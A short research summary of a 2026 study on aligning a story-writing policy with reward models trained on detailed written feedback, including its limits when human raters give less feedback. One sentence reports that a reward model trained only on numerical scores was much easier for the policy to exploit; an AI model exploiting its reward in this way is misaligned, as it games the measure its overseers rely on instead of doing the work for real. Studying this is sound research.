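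Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a reward model for short stories on detailed feedback, and repeatedly retrained it on new feedback about the policy's latest stories. With full written feedback, the policy achieved about 80% of the improvement from direct expert scoring, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments. A reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit. However, the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a full analysis of every story. A paid rater, who can get tired or bored and has a 50-word limit, may give a reward model much less to learn from.
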